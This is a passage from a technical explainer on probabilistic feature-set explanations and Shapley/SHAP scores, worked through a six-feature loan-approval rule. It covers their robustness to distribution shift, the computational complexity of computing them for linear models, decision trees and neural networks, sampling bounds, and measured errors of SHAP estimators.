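The Shapley scores change more. The guarantor overtakes income to become the highest-scoring feature, because guarantors are now rarer and having one makes a larger difference to the chance of acceptance. Collateral falls from a tie for second place to last, slightly below a single credit record, because it adds little to the chance of acceptance without a guarantor.

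A simple bound limits the damage to a probabilistic explanation. Consider only the applicants who share the fixed features. If no combination of the other features becomes more than r times as common among them, then the failures can become at most r times as common. A set with a same-class probability of δ therefore still has one of at least

1 − r(1 − δ).

For a 95% explanation and r = 2, the bound is 90%. In the loan example, applicants without a guarantor rise from 50% to 90% of all applicants, so r is 1.8 and the bound for {1,4} is about 0.66. The true figure is higher, at 0.7625, because many of the combinations that became more common still lead to acceptance.

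The bound depends only on applicants who share the fixed features. If the features are independent, v({1,4}) stays the same when a steady income becomes rarer, since every applicant the explanation covers has one. The Shapley scores would still change, because they also use the sets in which income is not fixed.

Changes in the relationships between features can do more harm, especially with conditional filling. Suppose the database stops updating the copied feature, x2, so that it is no longer related to x1. The same-class probability of an explanation that names only x2 then falls from 1 to 1/2. Interventional filling would never have produced that explanation, but its stated probabilities may not have matched real cases even before the change, as with the anchors for handwritten digits.

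A lender can check a probabilistic explanation by collecting recent applicants who share the fixed features and counting how many the model accepts. By the earlier sampling bound, 738 randomly sampled such applicants are enough. Only a quarter of applicants have both a steady income and a good record 4, so the lender would need about 2,950 applicants to test {1,4}. An explanation with more features would require a larger pool.

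The base value is the one number in a list of Shapley scores that is easy to check. If the lender had told the applicant that her scores were measured against an acceptance rate of 0.4375, anyone could compare this with the current rate of 0.2875 and see that the scores were out of date. If the two rates matched, the scores could still be out of date, because the overall rate can stay the same while individual features become more or less common.

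## What it costs to compute either explanation with its promise intact

The loan rule has only six features, so a program can calculate v(S) exactly for all 64 sets. Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, and 50 features give more than 10¹⁵. A program that explains a larger model therefore needs a shortcut, and with some shortcuts the guarantee that made the explanation attractive no longer holds.

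The two explanations involve three separate problems: computing v(S) for a given set, finding a small set that reaches δ, and computing all the Shapley values. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) treats the first as a problem of its own, called Count-Completions. Theorists classify such problems by how fast the work grows in the worst case. The examples below assume yes-or-no features.

| Class | Kind of problem | Example |
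|---|---|---|
| P | The running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size (polynomial time) | Computing v(S) for a decision tree |
| NP | Does a solution exist, if checking a proposed one is quick? | Does a tree have a δ-sufficient set of at most k features? |
| coNP | Do all cases pass, if one counterexample settles the matter? | Does S guarantee a neural network's class? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | Is there a choice for which all cases pass? | Does a network have a sufficient set of at most k features? |
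| #P | How many cases pass? | How many completions keep a linear model's class? |
| PP | Do more than half of the cases pass? | Is v(S) at least δ for a network? |
| NP^PP | Is there a choice for which more than half of the cases pass? | Does a network have a δ-sufficient set of at most k features? |

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve such problems. This would follow if P and NP are different, but nobody has proved that they are.

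### Checking a set and searching for one

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for neural networks and any δ of at least 1/2 and less than 1, the search is NP^PP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in that class. A program may have to consider a huge number of sets, and checking even one of them is PP-hard. Sampling makes the checks quick if small errors in v are acceptable, but finding a set close to the smallest size is still NP-hard.

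*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, this factor is about 500. Listing all 1,000 features gives a set at most 1,000 times as large as the smallest, if the smallest has at least one feature, so in the worst case a fast method can do little better than listing everything.

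Checking a set is easy in a decision tree. Each completion ends at exactly one leaf, the end point of a path of tests. If the features are independent, the probability of reaching a leaf is a product with one factor for each feature on its path. A fixed feature contributes 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails, and a free feature contributes the probability that it passes. v(S) is the sum of these products over all leaves with the instance's class.

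The search is still hard. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas et al., 2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds a smallest δ-sufficient set for every tree. For δ below 1, the same is true of subset-minimal sets. Greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal set quickly at δ = 1, but below 1 it can stop before reaching one, as it did with the payment filter.

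Allowing some leeway in δ doesn't help either. Subercaseaux and colleagues restate a 2023 theorem by Kozachinskiy that, for decision trees, methods allowed to use any threshold within ε of δ can still produce explanations larger than necessary by a factor of about d^(1−α). The theorem assumes that satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning one that is only somewhat slower than polynomial. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but still common.

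These results concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, and that leading solvers for one broad family of them have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. A user can also settle for a locally minimal set, which may still contain a smaller qualifying one. Izza and colleagues prove that finding such a set takes polynomial time for decision trees and pseudo-polynomial time for naive Bayes classifiers, meaning that the running time also depends on how large the numbers in the model are.

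### A faster search for linear models

Linear models have the opposite difficulty. If every feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the highest-scored features form the best set of each size, so the search is easy. But computing v(S) exactly is #P-hard, because it requires counting the combinations of free features whose weights reach the threshold.

Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the exact count with a randomised algorithm:

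1. Choose a threshold δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Sort the features by score.
3. Take the top half of the list and estimate its v from random completions.
4. If the estimate is at least δ*, look for a shorter list, and otherwise for a longer one. Keep halving the range until one length remains.

The random threshold is meant to make near-ties unlikely. If v is 0.9499999 and δ is 0.95, no reasonable number of draws can show which is larger. With probability at least 1 − γ, the algorithm returns a smallest set for some threshold within ε of δ. Its running time is roughly proportional to d/(ε²γ²), ignoring logarithms. According to Subercaseaux and colleagues, linear models are the first class of models with a positive result of this kind.

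They acknowledge that the method already takes a lot of computation with 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. With base-2 logarithms for the halving steps, their formula requires drawing about 300 million completions at each of up to nine steps. With that many draws, the proof guarantees success with a probability of only 97%, and reaching 99% takes about ten times as many.

They leave reducing this computation to future work, but their definition of success seems to allow a version that needs far fewer draws. Suppose the algorithm keeps δ itself as the threshold and estimates each v only to within 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 375 draws at each of nine steps, or about 3,400 in total, make all nine estimates that accurate with 99% probability. If the search then returns the top k features, their v is at least δ − 0.1, and the v of the top k − 1 is below δ + 0.1. Each added feature raises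 v until it reaches 1, so some threshold within 0.1 of δ is above the v of the top k − 1 and no higher than the v of the top k. The top k features are a smallest set for that threshold, although the user no longer learns exactly what the threshold is.

An ε of 0.1 also allows a large error, since a set that should reach 0.95 might reach only 0.85. Reducing ε to 0.01 would require 100 times as much computation for either version.

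### Which models allow exact Shapley values

Shapley values computed from v add up to 1 − v(∅), so computing all of them exactly also gives v(∅) and must be hard whenever computing v(∅) is hard. For a linear classifier, computing v(∅) is #P-hard, and so is computing the exact scores for the class. The exact scores for the weighted sum are easy to compute, since each is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Whether exact scores are feasible to compute can therefore depend on which output they explain.

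Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, use the same total to prove that computing exact scores is NP-hard for recurrent neural networks, which process sequences. With exact scores, one could determine whether a network accepts at least one input of a given length, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

Shapley values are easier to compute for decision trees with independent features because the additivity axiom lets a program compute the values for each leaf separately and add them up. For a single leaf, the value of a set is a product with one factor per feature, and the program can quickly sum such products over all sets of a given size without listing the sets. Marzouk and colleagues recount that Arenas and colleagues (2023) proved that exact scores take polynomial time for a broad class of Boolean circuits, which includes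 binary decision trees, when the features are independent.

Without independence, the difficulty of computing Shapley scores depends on how the free features get their values. Van den Broeck and colleagues (2022) showed that the scores are NP-hard even for decision trees if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution. The scores are also NP-hard when conditional filling draws from a finite dataset, using only cases that share the fixed values. Computing any one v(S) from a dataset only requires counting rows, but combining the values for so many sets is hard. Marzouk and colleagues prove that with interventional filling, which ignores the fixed values when it draws the rest, the scores can be computed in polynomial time for trees and linear regression. Their result also covers hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state links each feature to the next.

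The same result covers groups of trees whose outputs are added or averaged, because the scores are additive. It doesn't cover trees that decide by majority vote, because the majority decision is not a sum of the trees' outputs. For these classifiers, and for neural networks, the scores are hard to compute even if a single reference case supplies all the missing values. The proof for networks constructs a network that imitates a weighted vote. A voter's score then shows whether that voter can ever change the result, and deciding that it never can is coNP-complete.

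The table summarises the position for independent, evenly drawn yes-or-no features when the scored output is the class.

| Model | Computing v(S) | Finding a smallest δ-sufficient set | Computing exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | hard | fast if δ may move slightly | hard |
| Decision tree | fast | hard | fast |
| Neural network | hard | hard | hard |

For decision trees, the full list of Shapley scores is easier to compute than the short probabilistic explanation. A Shapley value is an average, so a program can handle each leaf separately. To find a short explanation, the program has to choose one set of features for all the leaves at once, and fixing a feature may make one leaf more likely and another less likely.

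Corrected SHAP scores, which are zero exactly for irrelevant features, can lose this advantage. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for the Boolean circuits that Arenas and colleagues studied. Anyone who computed the corrected scores could immediately tell which features are relevant, so no polynomial-time method can compute them for all such circuits unless P = NP.

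*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other kinds of model, including Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks, but concludes that these methods generally require a structure the algorithm can exploit. For models without such structure, users have to rely on estimates.

### What a sample can promise

Sampling can estimate v(S) for any model that a program can run. For an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence, the earlier bound requires

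ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,612 draws,

however many features there are. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Greater confidence is cheaper, since 99.9999% also takes only about four times as many.

The calculation assumes that someone chose S before making the draws. A search instead chooses S after the draws, by picking a set with a high estimate. Suppose it tests 20 sets with 100 new draws each, and v is really 0.9 for all of them. Each set has about a 6% chance of scoring 0.95 or more by luck, but the chance that at least one does is about 70%. If one does, the search would present it as a 95% explanation.

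One remedy is to make each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each must have a failure probability of 0.05/1,000, which raises the requirement to about 13,200 draws per test. Subercaseaux and colleagues include such an allowance for the halving steps in their algorithm. A search that reuses the same draws needs a larger allowance, covering every set it might have tested, because earlier results determine which sets it tests next. Even for all 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets of 500 features, about 438,000 draws are enough, so the main obstacle is the number of sets to examine, not the accuracy of the estimates.

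The other remedy is to finish the search and then test the chosen set on 4,612 fresh draws. These draws had no part in the selection, so the original bound applies. The estimate should be at least 0.97 to guarantee 0.95, since it may be off by 0.02. If the set fails and the search continues, the next test has to account for the repeated attempt.

An explanation that passes the test has two probabilities attached. For the rejected bank customer, 0.95 is the share of completions that the model also rejects, while the 95% confidence describes how reliably the test supports that claim. If a bank issued 10,000 explanations at this confidence level, up to 500 could be expected to fall below the 0.95 share. Raising the confidence level takes little extra computation, so a bank has little reason to stop at 95%.

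Sampling can't guarantee that an explanation has no exceptions. Three million draws without an exception would show with 95% confidence that v is above 0.999999, but the next draw could still be an exception. Establishing δ = 1 requires a method that examines the model itself or checks every completion.

Shapley values can also be estimated by sampling. A program draws a random order of the features and a random completion, then records whether adding feature i to the features before it makes the class start or stop matching the instance's. If the features are independent, the average of these changes estimates the feature's score. Each change is −1, 0 or 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 18,400 draws are enough for an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence.

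That accuracy may be useless in a large model, because the scores add up to at most 1. With 500 features, the average score is at most 0.002, so an error of 0.02 could be larger than most of the scores. The bound requires about 184 million draws per feature to reduce the error to 0.0002. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since most of the changes are zero, but a small sample can easily put features in the wrong order.

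### How far SHAP's estimates were from exact scores

Huang and Marques-Silva measured such errors in their 2023 experiments on trees from six datasets. They gave the public SHAP software data drawn uniformly from all possible inputs, to match the distribution in their exact calculation. SHAP's scores never matched the exact Shapley values, and it ranked the features in the same order in only 113 of 3,200 instances, or 3.5%. In more than 70% of instances, it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order (a model with ten features has 45 pairs).

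SHAP matched the exact order in 50 of the 64 mux6 instances but in none from four other datasets. Counting misordered pairs may exaggerate the problem. If the xd6 tree follows the simple rule suggested earlier, six features in the published example have exactly equal scores, so even the smallest estimation error would reorder them. The counts don't measure the size of the errors, and they apply to the software as it was in 2023.

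For neural networks, researchers long had exact scores to compare with only in very small problems. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) extends this to larger problems by grouping sets of features. Each group contains all the sets that include certain features and exclude certain others. Techniques for proving limits on a network's output then give lower and upper limits on what a feature could contribute to any set in the group. Multiplying these limits by the group's share of the Shapley weights and summing over all groups gives a lower and an upper bound on the score. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits some of the groups.

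If a group includes r features and excludes s − r others, its share of the weights is

1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)],

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s. In the loan rule, income contributes nothing to the eight sets that contain both the guarantor and the collateral. Here r and s are both 2, so this single group settles a third of the total weight.

With up to 20 features, listing all the sets was faster than the new method. With more, the listing program ran out of memory, while the new method computed exact scores for a dataset with 25 features in a median of 316 seconds. It also produced useful bounds for a dataset with 60 features in 13 seconds but failed on three datasets with fewer features, so the structure of the network evidently matters as well as the number of features.

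Boetius and colleagues then tested the estimators. KernelSHAP, the popular method from Lundberg and Lee, and the newer TreeMSR could not match the new method's accuracy within the available memory. A single estimate was much faster but came with no measure of its error. Running KernelSHAP 100 times to measure the variation took 346 seconds on a mushroom dataset, compared with 25 for the exact calculation. On a loan default dataset, the repeated runs were slightly faster than the exact calculation, at 123 seconds compared with 133. LeverageSHAP, another recent estimator, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

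"Exact" here means exact for the chosen reference data. The runtime comparison took the missing feature values from a sample of 100 cases. For an output between 0 and 1, that sample size estimates the average for one set of features only to within about 0.14 at 95% confidence. Scores calculated without error can therefore still differ from those for the whole population.

### Explaining the model as a whole

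Bassan and colleagues show that finding a small set of features is easier when the set explains the whole model instead of a single prediction. Their global value, the average of v(S) over all instances, is the probability that two random instances get the same class if they agree on the features in S and are otherwise drawn independently.

This average can't fall when S grows. If a share p of the cases in a group is accepted, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the group into smaller ones with different acceptance rates, and the average of the squared rates is at least the square of the average rate. In the loan rule, the global value is 0.508 with nothing fixed. Fixing income splits applicants into groups with acceptance rates of 0.625 and 0.25, which raises the value to 0.578.

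If the features are independent, the global value is also supermodular, which means that a feature adds at least as much to a set as to any smaller part of that set. Collateral adds 0.070 by itself, 0.078 after income and 0.141 after the guarantor. The first loan applicant's own v is not supermodular, because collateral adds less after income than it does alone.

For the global value, greedy deletion always ends at a subset-minimal set. Bassan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features and, when the distribution is a finite dataset, for any model that is quick to run. For a single instance, finding a subset-minimal set is still NP-hard for decision trees with independent features, and for neural networks and tree ensembles when the distribution is a finite dataset.

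Supermodularity helps with the harder task of finding a smallest set. For a fixed dataset and independent features, Bassan and colleagues prove that adding features greedily gives a set within a bounded factor of the smallest. The factor depends on how much more features contribute together than alone, so it may be large. For explanations of a single instance, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one case.

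A dataset can also make a global explanation meaningless. If every applicant in it has a different income, conditional filling matches each applicant only with herself. Income alone then has a global value of 1, whether or not the lender uses it. Grouping incomes into ranges would avoid this, but the result would depend on the ranges.

With δ at 0.8, greedy deletion on the loan rule drops the three credit records and returns income, guarantor and collateral, with a global value of 0.8125. This value is an average over applicants, not the share of each decision that the three features settle. The three features fully determine the decision for five eighths of applicants. The other three eighths have a steady income but lack a guarantor, collateral or both, so their decisions depend on the credit records, and their chance of acceptance is 50%.
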